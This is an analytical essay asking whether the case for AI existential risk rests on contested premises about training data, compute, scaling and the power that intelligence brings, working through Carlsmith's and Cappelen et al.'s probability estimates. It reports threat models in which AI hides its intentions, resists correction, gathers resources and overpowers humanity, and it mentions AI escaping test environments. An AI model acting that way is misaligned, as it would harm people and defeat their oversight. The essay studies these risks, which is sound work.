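# Does the case for AI existential risk depend on contested premises about data, compute and the usefulness of intelligence?

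## What is the argument, and where do data, compute and intelligence come into it?

The argument for existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concludes that AI systems could cause human extinction, or could take the future out of human hands for good. In outline it has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they may destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

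The two-premise argument above comes from *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, though the paper states the second premise more strongly, with "will" instead of "may". Other writers divide the argument into more premises (the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses six), but two are enough to show what critics dispute. Much of the criticism concerns empirical claims that seem to underlie the premises: that developers will not run out of training data, that they can build enough computing power, and that greater intelligence brings decisive power.

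*Extremely powerful* AI is AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, whether it descends from today's chatbots or uses a technique nobody has invented yet. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future, and existential risk is the chance of one. Cappelen and colleagues use a narrower definition, which includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI systems govern and people still run their own private lives. They point out that doom is less probable under a stricter definition, so two people who quote different odds may have different events in mind.

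### Who has put it forward

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The danger appears only in a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

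Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the proviso into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the title word for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, and it has kept that meaning since. Bostrom argued that such a system could outmanoeuvre people whenever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

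Yudkowsky and Soares make the bluntest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with human ones, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades. MIRI's shorter statement, *The Problem*, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and forcefully, which is a high estimate even among people worried about AI. The same document includes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three most cited living AI scientists: 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%.

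### How developers make a model

Good had no working machine to point to, but his successors can point to the large language model, and the objections about data and compute are about this kind of machine. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in detail in *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to their book. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, because its design is simple by current standards and its numbers are public.

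The "405B" refers to its 405 billion *parameters*, adjustable numbers that start out random and are tuned during training. The software splits text into *tokens*, word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The software looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each token in the input, passes those lists through 126 layers of arithmetic involving the parameters, and calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

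*Pretraining* is the stage that gives the parameters useful values. Developers feed in text, nearly all of it written by people, and compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would have made the right token more probable, and makes those changes. Meta did this over 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. No engineer programmed in any grammar or chemistry. The model picked up whatever it has of either because it helped with prediction, and nobody can read that knowledge off the parameters afterwards.

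*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Llama needs about 810 trillion of them to process 1,000 tokens, which works out at two per parameter per token. Training is dearer, because it also has to find the correction for every parameter, and it comes to about six:

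training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This calculation explains why data and compute often appear in the same arguments. Training the same model on twice the text takes twice the compute. A company with ten times the chips can use them in pretraining only if it finds more text, builds a model with more parameters, or does both.

The calculation is a little more complicated for newer models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the Chinese company's current flagship model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that each token passes through only some of the parameters, in this case 49 billion. If we count only those, the calculation gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used for Llama, even though the model has four times as many parameters.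 This estimate is crude and ignores the extra compute needed to handle long documents. The total number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a model took.

After pretraining comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and training rewards the successful attempts, making similar ones more likely. In the first well-known uses, the reward was based on human judgements. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of eight years of language models, traces ChatGPT, released in November 2022, back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way to follow instructions. People are now less central to the process. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as much of mathematics and programming, a simple rule or a test program can determine the reward. For other tasks, DeepSeek-AI wrote scoring guides and had the model itself grade the attempts, using only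 a small set of human annotations. This matters for the dispute over data because in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training material.

Running a finished model also takes compute, and since late 2024 developers have been using more of it there to get better results. OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to write out long reasoning before it answers, and then letting it write more, raises its scores in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings for how much it reasons, from a quick reply to a maximum-effort mode. Its smaller version, with only 13 billion parameters active per token, achieves results comparable to the larger one's on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to reason for longer, but it stays behind on knowledge, which extra reasoning does not supply. Yudkowsky and Soares caution in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* that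 training and running are separate only because of how present algorithms work, and a future method might end that separation.

*Scaling* means improving models by adding parameters, training data and compute. A scaling law is the observed pattern that, as these inputs grow together, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve that researchers can extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. This pattern makes companies willing to pay for scaling. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same *fraction* of the remaining avoidable error, so each further step takes ten times as much compute and removes less error. Researchers write the law as a formula with separate terms for parameters and data.

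The scaling law concerns error in predicting text and doesn't show that lower error leads to dangerous ability. Cappelen and colleagues support that further step with evidence that models trained with more compute tend to develop new capabilities, and to develop them nonlinearly. They also report the contrary view, which they associate with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that planning cannot come from scaling at all and needs a new kind of architecture.

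### Where each contested claim enters

Data and compute bear on the first premise. If extremely powerful AI depends on scaling, a shortage of text, chips or electricity could prevent its development. In the extreme case, which Cappelen and colleagues call a *technical plateau*, scientific or physical barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. The reasons they list for expecting one include the worries that too little human text remains to train new models and that models will fail to learn from *synthetic data*, meaning training data produced by models rather than people.

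Not every argument for the first premise takes that form. MIRI argues more generally that nothing special happens at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not enlarge the human brain much further without widening the birth canal, which would have hindered walking, whereas an AI can sometimes be given ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI doesn't mention a supply of web pages in any of these points, although the one about chips assumes that somebody can make and power them. The Go example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Go has fixed rules and results that can be judged perfectly, and a program can practise against itself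 indefinitely. Curing a disease or running a war doesn't offer those conditions. But MIRI needs the example only to show that human performance is not a natural stopping point, and it does show that.

The usefulness of intelligence is harder to place. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, outlines the standard case before criticising it. In this outline, the final step can happen in two ways. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly through exceptional skill at technology and strategy, or it might gradually come to control the future by accruing power and resources, which its far greater intelligence would make more available to it than to people. Both paths require cognitive ability to turn into control over the world. The *returns to intelligence* are the extra ability to achieve goals that comes from extra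 cognitive ability.

In the two-premise version, the step from intelligence to power is contained in the words "extremely powerful". Suppose a company builds a system that beats every living person at every written examination, but is no better than a competent politician at winning allies or a competent general at winning wars. Most people would call it a superintelligence, but it would not be extremely powerful, and if AI never got any further, the first premise would be false. In Grace's outline, the same doubt about whether intelligence brings power arises at the end, after superhuman systems exist and have bad goals. The argument needs this step somewhere, but where it appears depends on how the author divided the argument, so there is little point in asking which premise a sceptic about intelligence really rejects.

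The second premise also depends on a claim about goals, and most of the technical literature on AI safety is about this claim. The worry is that training shapes behaviour without reliably instilling the aims that developers intend, and that a capable system with the wrong aims has reason to resist correction and gather resources, since both help with almost any aim. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways in which humanity might survive extremely powerful AI: the systems' goals keep them from destroying it (*alignment*), or people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals (*oversight*). Grace lists many objections to the claim about goals. But someone can doubt that the data will last, or that intelligence is so useful, and still agree with MIRI entirely about goals.

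### False, unproven, or merely late

"AI is running out of data" can express three different objections. It could mean that the shortage will stop AI for good, which would make the first premise false. It could mean that nobody has shown that a substitute for human text will work, which would leave the premise unproven. Or it could mean that the shortage will delay AI by thirty years, in which case the premise may well come true, but later than its supporters claim. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, and a reply to one doesn't answer the others.

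Disproving the first premise requires a strong claim. The boldest is that superintelligence is impossible, or even incoherent, because intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities, not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Cappelen and colleagues take this seriously but point to Bostrom's reply that we can imagine a mind that has ordinary human thoughts and runs a trillion times faster than a human one. That idea is coherent, whatever we call such a mind, but this doesn't show that such a machine is possible. A critic could still argue that physics or economics rules it out, and proving this would defeat the argument.

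Most criticism, including Grace's, is more modest. She calls the items on her list "gaps" and says that a gap may be fillable. She adds that she might even think a given gap can probably be filled, without knowing how. A reader persuaded by her list should be less confident that catastrophe is coming, but the list does not by itself justify confidence that it isn't.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, as Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't show whether such a machine will ever exist. How much a delay matters depends on the argument. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, so they can reply that worries about data and architecture bear on the next few decades "rather than millennia". MIRI can't give that reply, because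 its authors would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades off, and they call for emergency policy on that basis. A thirty-year delay would be consistent with Cappelen and colleagues' premise, but it would make MIRI's forecast wrong and remove much of the reason for emergency policy.

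## Which empirical premises does the argument need?

Critics often treat the argument as if it fails when any one of its premises does. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of objections to worry about AI, quotes one critic who counts the many ifs on the way to catastrophe, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". The survey answers that AI already does harm. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a technology can do plenty of harm without threatening human survival. It is more useful to ask whether the argument needs every premise.

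We can test whether the argument needs a premise by supposing that the premise is false and checking whether the remaining premises still support the conclusion. This is a stricter test than simply not assuming the premise. If the conclusion is still supported, the argument's supporters can ignore the dispute about that premise. Otherwise, how much the dispute matters depends on how likely the premise is to be false.

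Five premises are worth testing in this way:

1. Human text suffices for training.
2. Compute keeps growing at recent rates.
3. Current methods, scaled up, lead to general intelligence, meaning the ability to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.
4. AI research accelerates itself, because AI systems speed up the work on their successors.
5. Superintelligence yields decisive power, enough to defeat any human opposition.

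The argument also needs its claims about goals and control, which this test leaves aside.

### A decade, a century, a few thousand years

The result of the test depends on how soon a supporter of the argument thinks AI could become extremely powerful. The answer could be within about ten years, this century, or, as Cappelen and colleagues hold, within a few thousand years. A system built by 2036 will also have been built by 2100, so evidence for the ten-year claim supports the other two, but doubts about it may not apply to them.

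Over ten years, the claim still holds if human text runs short, provided that other material can replace it. Developers already use some such material in reinforcement learning, where models generate much of the data they learn from. If compute grows more slowly than it has recently, the claim depends on algorithms that get more out of each operation. Both replacements are plausible but uncertain.

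Losing the third premise weakens the argument more. If current methods stall below general intelligence, someone would have to invent a successor, get it to work and scale it up within ten years, which is possible. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that scaling will be enough. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026. Yet he founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, so he evidently rejects the third premise without concluding that superintelligence is out of reach.

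Some forecasts for this decade depend on the fourth premise. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI agents become great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025 and then improve themselves at an ever-increasing pace. But not every early forecast needs the premise, because people can do all the research themselves if current methods scale far enough.

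Without the fifth premise, MIRI's version fails regardless of when superintelligence arrives, because it relies on a superintelligence easily winning a conflict with humanity. The argument would then have to rely on a catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence, such as one caused by very large numbers of human-level systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that AI could become a source of existential risk without even reaching human level.

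Over a century, the first four premises matter little. If text runs short in 2028, researchers have another seventy years to find a way of learning from less. The second premise couldn't hold for that long anyway. Compute that doubled every year until 2100 would grow by a factor of about 10²², and the Brookings commentary is right that exponential growth in a finite system has to stop. The century version of the argument needs somebody, at some point, to have enough compute for a method that works. It also needs the fifth premise, or the way around it. Over a few thousand years, even that premise can be weaker, because power has centuries to build up slowly.

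MIRI also makes a conditional claim in *The Problem*: "If anyone builds ASI" (artificial superintelligence), "everyone dies". This claim doesn't need any of the first four premises, because it leaves open whether anyone will build such a system, and when. For the same reason, it doesn't imply that there is any risk. A reader who is certain that nobody will ever build a superintelligence can accept it without worrying. To argue for a policy, MIRI has to add its view that such AI may be close.

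| Version | Human text suffices | Compute grows at recent rates | Current methods scale | AI research accelerates itself | Superintelligence gives decisive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely powerful AI within about ten years | Replaceable by other training material | Replaceable by better algorithms | Close to essential: a successor would have to arrive and mature in time | Replaceable if current methods scale far enough | Essential, unless human-level systems can be dangerous enough |
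| Extremely powerful AI this century | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Essential, with the same exception |
| Extremely powerful AI within a few thousand years | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Slowly accumulated power is enough |
| Catastrophe *if* anyone builds a superintelligence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |

The top row is weaker than its separate entries suggest, because each replacement depends on something else in the row. Models need compute to produce their own training material. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute, and they would have to come quickly, perhaps with AI doing the research. If training text ran out, compute stopped growing and AI did not speed up its own development, it would be hard to see what could produce extremely powerful AI in ten years.

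These failures could also share a cause. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that some people expect another "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. If investors stopped paying for data centres, both training runs and experiments would be held back. The century version of the argument could withstand this more easily, since a twenty-year winter would leave more than fifty years until 2100.

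### What a technical plateau would take

The few-thousand-year version comes from a paper by Cappelen and colleagues, who ask what one has to assume to conclude that AI won't cause a catastrophe. As the philosopher Dung points out in a commentary on the paper, most authors ask instead what one has to assume to conclude that it will. Cappelen and colleagues call the four possible answers to their question *survival stories*: a technical plateau, a lasting ban on AI research, alignment and oversight.

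On this view, the sceptic also has something to prove. Running out of text would cause a technical plateau only if nobody, over thousands of years, found a way to train on less text or on something else. Cappelen and colleagues also count a plateau as real only if it rules out both AI that turns on people and AI that a terrorist group could use to destroy them.

They give three reasons for doubting that such a barrier exists. Human-level AI could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described, though the philosopher David Thorstad disputes this reasoning. Human-level systems might also be dangerous in large enough numbers. And recent progress suggests that human-level AI is on its way, because capabilities have improved fairly predictably with compute. They reply that the worries about planning, scarce text and synthetic data matter more over decades than over millennia.

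The reply is sound, but it weakens one of the paper's own reasons. If the limits of scaling mostly concern the next few decades, so do its successes. Success by 2040 would settle the question for every later date, though failure by then would settle very little. Still, a reader who takes no view on scaling is left with fewer reasons than the paper offers, mainly that a few thousand years is a long time, that many people will be trying, and that nobody has identified a permanent barrier.

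A long time horizon helps overcome only some obstacles to extremely powerful AI. If, for example, each century has a 5% chance of producing such AI when no earlier century has, the chance of at least one success over thirty centuries is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. But this calculation assumes that success is possible in every century. If physics forbids such AI, the chance is zero however long the period. Most worries about text and chips describe temporary shortages, so the long horizon answers them, but it doesn't make a permanent barrier any less likely.

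Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne loosened the requirement about power in their published replies to critics. They consider relatively weak AI systems that cause human extinction over hundreds of years, and they deny that this would be a technical plateau, since the systems proved powerful enough in the end. Their version therefore doesn't need the fifth premise in the form of a quick and decisive advantage. But "extremely powerful" now covers systems that few people would describe that way. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the second harder to defend, because people would presumably find it easier to notice and correct a weak system over hundreds of years than to stop a superintelligence.

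### What the human brain proves

Nobody has identified a permanent barrier, but perhaps nobody has looked hard enough. The usual reason for thinking there is none, at least up to human level, is that humans already have general intelligence.

The argument is that the brain, a physical object, achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts and relatively few words. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for twenty years would reach about 220 million, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 12 trillion, more than fifty thousand times as many. On this argument, general intelligence doesn't require as much text and electricity as AI developers need now. A shortage of either would limit present methods, but some other method could avoid that limit.

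Counting only words makes the brain look more data-efficient than it is, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and moving things and observing what happens. Evolution has also already shaped the child's brain, whereas an untrained model starts from random numbers. One sceptical argument that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list is that evolution amounted to an enormous computation that would be hard to repeat. Supporters can reply that whatever evolution passes on has to fit into the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. The genome's size limits how much built-in knowledge a brain can start with, but not how much search it took to find that knowledge, and engineers might have to repeat some of the search.

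The first premise is about capabilities, so it doesn't require machines to be sentient. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom the Brookings commentary cites, argues that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that language models contain nothing capable of supporting experience. If she is right, language models may never deserve to be called generally intelligent, but a program that could design a pathogen would be just as dangerous if it had no feelings.

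The brain is good evidence that no law of nature forbids general intelligence on modest resources, but it doesn't show how to build it. People watched birds for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane. The Sun runs on fusion, but no power station sells electricity from fusion yet. An existing example doesn't establish when people will be able to imitate it, or set an upper limit on the resources they will need. MIRI itself grants that computer hardware is currently far less energy efficient than the brain. The argument from the brain therefore gives a lot of support to the version of the case that allows thousands of years, some to the version that allows a century, and almost none to a forecast about 2036.

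Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that people are far better at applying what they have learned to new situations. This gap may favour the sceptics in the short run. It is a reason to doubt the third premise, because current methods seem to lack something that brains have. But it is equally a reason to doubt that a shortage of text could be a permanent obstacle, because brains are proof that the missing thing exists.

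The brain's existence also doesn't prove anything about intelligence above human level, so MIRI argues separately that human level is not a ceiling. Besides the points about transistor speed and skull size, its argument rests on the claim that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for a general intelligence. Humans are a young species and are bad even at some basic tools of science, such as mental arithmetic. Computers can have far larger working memories, and engineers can redesign software that is already in use. MIRI concludes that AI is much less likely to get stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists.

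These points make it implausible that the limit of intelligence happens to coincide with the cleverest members of one species. They are less convincing about how long AI would take to surpass those people. On that question, MIRI relies on a pattern in which AI far outperforms every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Board games and protein structure prediction fit this pattern well, but writing fits it badly, since models have produced passable fiction for several years without outdoing the best novelists. MIRI expects weak AI to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, so this exception doesn't refute its view. But it does suggest that AI could take a long time to go from competent to superhuman at some skills, and the decade version requires that time to be short.

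### The critics who say it all rests on scaling

The July 2025 commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, is one critique of the third premise. It argues that AI firms are "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity. It attributes the industry's contrary view to a belief in scaling, aided by more efficient algorithms and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

The commentary cites several pieces of evidence against this belief. During 2024 the industry apparently recognised that scaling up training had "hit a wall", with each increase in data and compute bringing smaller gains. Companies turned to using more compute when running models, but the improvements were smaller than earlier ones and confined to fields such as mathematics and coding, where there are clear answers to train on. OpenAI had trouble with its GPT-5 project and released the result as GPT-4.5, a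 modest advance that still made up answers about 37% of the time. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

Some of the commentary is already dated, including its finding that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball on the state of the debate in August 2026. Ball recalls that a couple of years earlier, people argued over whether AI would make mathematical breakthroughs on its own or break out of its test environment and hack things on the internet. He now regards both questions as settled. Neither achievement amounts to general intelligence, but they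 suggest that AI kept improving after 2024.

The survey result has held up better because it concerns the method and sets no date, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one the commentary draws from it. A researcher who thinks that scaling alone won't produce general intelligence may expect the missing ingredient in three years or in a hundred, and the survey question didn't distinguish between these views. The commentary itself describes several proposals for supplying that ingredient and reaching general intelligence. Gary Marcus favours a return to symbolic reasoning, in which programs manipulate explicit rules and facts. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, want systems to learn from data that they generate by interacting with their environment.

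The Brookings commentary does not reject the argument for existential risk either. It calls alignment a major unsolved problem, says that building generally intelligent systems without progress on it "seems to be extremely risky", and concludes that the danger must eventually be faced. It disputes the timing, and therefore whether researchers should divert attention to alignment from more immediate problems. It rejects the first row of the table above and could accept the second.

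Defenders of the argument reply to critics of scaling that scaling is a reason to expect extremely powerful AI soon, but the argument itself doesn't need it to arrive soon. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy grant that current methods may not scale, but maintain that concern about the risk doesn't depend on its being imminent. They also respond to a comparison that the commentary borrows from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who likened worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They endorse the reply that companies are spending fortunes on more capable AI, whereas nobody is spending fortunes on moving billions of people to Mars. On this view, a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The reply works against the suggestion that the danger is fanciful, but it is weaker against the suggestion that the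 danger is distant, because people can spend a fortune on something for a long time without getting it.

### What a version without dates gives up

A claim that allows for any amount of delay is hard to refute, but it gives people much less reason to act. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking the relevant hardware, confining the research to a few monitored sites and agreeing in advance on who can order a shutdown. It argues that waiting to see what happens is probably not survivable, and the first reason it gives is the fast pace of development. Without that premise, the case for building the switch now is mostly lost, because there would be little reason to inspect today's chips for a danger many centuries away.

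A horizon of thousands of years also makes remedies harder to judge. A fifty-year ban would be a triumph for someone worried about this decade, but over a few thousand years it is a short delay. Cappelen and colleagues hope that AI accidents might provoke a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but they admit that none of their historical examples has shaped a technology for a thousand years. They also think that each survival story calls for a different response. Safety researchers should turn to less dramatic problems, such as misfiring systems and misinformation, if there is a strong technical plateau, and should otherwise prepare for something much worse. A reader who learns only that extremely powerful AI will probably exist at some point in the next three thousand years doesn't know which to do this year.

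Some policies depend more than others on when powerful AI will arrive. Mowshowitz thinks that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about its future capabilities. He separates people who expect AI to become far more capable from those who expect it to surpass people at nearly everything within their lifetimes. He argues that the weaker expectation already justifies more alignment research, safety testing, outside audits, transparency and liability rules, because these impose little burden and help against several dangers at once. In his view, only the stronger expectation could justify measures that impose a serious burden, such as an international pause in frontier development. He advocates these policies, and a company facing the liability rules might dispute that the burden is small. But the division seems right. The greater the burden a measure imposes today, the more its supporters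 need to show that the danger is near, and the more they need the premises in the top row.

Urgency also depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. If extremely powerful AI is sixty years away, the safety work is urgent if it takes fifty-five years but not if it takes five. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence itself. The Brookings commentary says there is "plenty of time" but doesn't estimate how long the work would take, and a distant date alone doesn't justify that claim.

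But an early start is useful only if people can do the work in advance. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, compared proposals for specific safety mechanisms to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Large language models did not exist then, and researchers now have real systems to study. Whether those are the right systems depends on the third premise. If scaled-up versions of current models will become extremely powerful, researchers are already studying early versions of the dangerous ones. If the danger will come from a method that nobody has invented yet, much of their research may not carry over, and Littman's objection still applies.

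## How far does doubt about one premise lower the estimated risk?

A reader who expects text or chips to run short has a reason to lower their estimate of the risk, but how far depends on what else the estimate contains. We can work this out using the calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety. The report gives a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070.

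The claims concern what he calls APS (*advanced*, *planning* and *strategically aware*) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and understands fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people.

| Premise | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
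|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
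| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is *conditional*, meaning it assumes the earlier premises are true. The 40% for disempowerment is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI disempowers humanity if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. His overall estimate of disempowerment is therefore lower than 40%.

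The two 40% figures, for alignment and disempowerment, account for most of the fall from 100% to 5%. Carlsmith thought that simply training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with alignment, and that tests would expose many faults before release. He also thought that a trillion-dollar disaster would still fall far short of ending human control, and that governments might act in time. Feasibility, the premise that doubts about data and compute challenge, lowers the estimate by only about a third.

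He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he put pessimistic and optimistic figures into the same calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for disasters in which AI seeks power but one of the premises is false.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change doesn't include a breakdown of the new figure, but a change of mind about feasibility can't explain all of the increase. If feasibility were certain, the other five figures would multiply to 7.9%, and adding two percentage points would still leave the result just under 10%.

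### Changing one number

With the other figures fixed, the total is simply 7.9% times the probability of feasibility. Halving the probability of feasibility halves the risk.

| Probability that people can build APS systems by 2070 | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.9% |
| 65% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% |
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 1.3% | 0.1% |

Someone who lowers the probability that powerful AI will be feasible by 2070 from 65% to 20% has gone from expecting it to doubting it, but their estimate of the total risk is still 1.6%. To get the total below 0.1% through feasibility alone, a sceptic has to be almost 99% sure that nobody will be able to build such systems affordably by 2070. A forecast that human text will run out around 2030 doesn't justify nearly that much confidence.

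The calculation is less straightforward for someone who doubts that intelligence is so useful, because this doubt affects both disempowerment and feasibility. It affects feasibility because an APS system by definition excels at tasks that bring power. Halving both figures cuts the total to about 1.3%, but this may count one doubt twice. The disempowerment figure applies only if the systems are already better than any human at strategy, persuasion or something similar, so a sceptic who thinks that intelligence won't bring those skills has already counted that doubt under feasibility.

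Keeping the other five figures fixed is a simplification too. If a chip shortage delays powerful AI by thirty years, safety researchers have thirty more years to work on alignment, which might make it less difficult. Doubt about compute would then lower the estimated risk by more than the table shows.

On the other hand, the total might fall less than in proportion to the feasibility figure. Suppose a sceptic gives feasibility 2% and turns out to be wrong. In most of the futures where that happens, AI has progressed much faster than the sceptic expected, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research. Carlsmith argues that fast progress gives people less time to learn from early failures, so the sceptic should perhaps use higher figures than Carlsmith's for the later premises. I know of no way to work out the size of either effect from the six numbers.

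### The same sum from the side of survival

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk that AI destroys humanity within a few thousand years. Humanity is destroyed only if all four of their survival stories fail, so they multiply the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. They calculate the risk using the chances that several imaginary readers might assign, and don't claim to have measured any of them.

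| Reader | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Small differences compound. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and ends up with a risk of destruction 6,561 times smaller. (The paper says that the optimist rates *survival* 6,561 times higher, which is a slip: 99.99% is only about three times 34%.)

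A technical plateau alone can't lower the estimated risk much here either. The moderate optimist would have to raise the probability of a plateau from 50% to 99.2% to bring the risk below 0.1% without changing any other figure, and a temporary shortage of text can't justify nearly that much confidence.

Cappelen and colleagues make the same point with rounder numbers. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a technical plateau or a ban will save humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk to 5% or less, you would also need to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. They conclude that optimists have to hold quite strong views about particular survival stories.

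The arithmetic is right, but 75% is not an unusual level of confidence. Carlsmith's original figures imply a 92% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe even if APS systems are feasible, though only up to 2070. The example shows that a sceptic about data and compute also needs an opinion about alignment, but not that this opinion would be hard to defend.

### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose that the only road out of a valley crosses six bridges, and a storm is coming. Half of all storms are mild, and each bridge has a 90% chance of standing in a mild storm. The other half are severe, and each bridge has a 10% chance of standing in a severe one. Each bridge's overall chance is therefore 50%, and multiplying 0.5 by itself six times gives a 1.6% chance that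 the road stays open. If the bridges stand or fall independently within each type of storm, the correct figure is about 27%, because all six have a 53% chance of surviving a mild storm.

The true chance that the road stays open is about 27%, because half of storms are mild and all six bridges stand in 53% of mild storms. Multiplying the bridges' individual chances gives the wrong answer because the same storm affects all of them. If the first bridge is standing, the storm was probably mild, so the chance for the second is 82%, not 50%. After five standing bridges, the chance for the sixth is almost 90%.

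Premises about AI can share causes in the same way. If companies have deployed dangerous systems and let them do a trillion dollars of damage, then companies and governments are handling AI badly and may well handle the next stage badly too. The dependence can also run the other way, because a disaster on that scale might frighten governments into acting. A forecaster has to imagine the world after the disaster and weigh both possibilities, which is much harder than reasoning about bridges.

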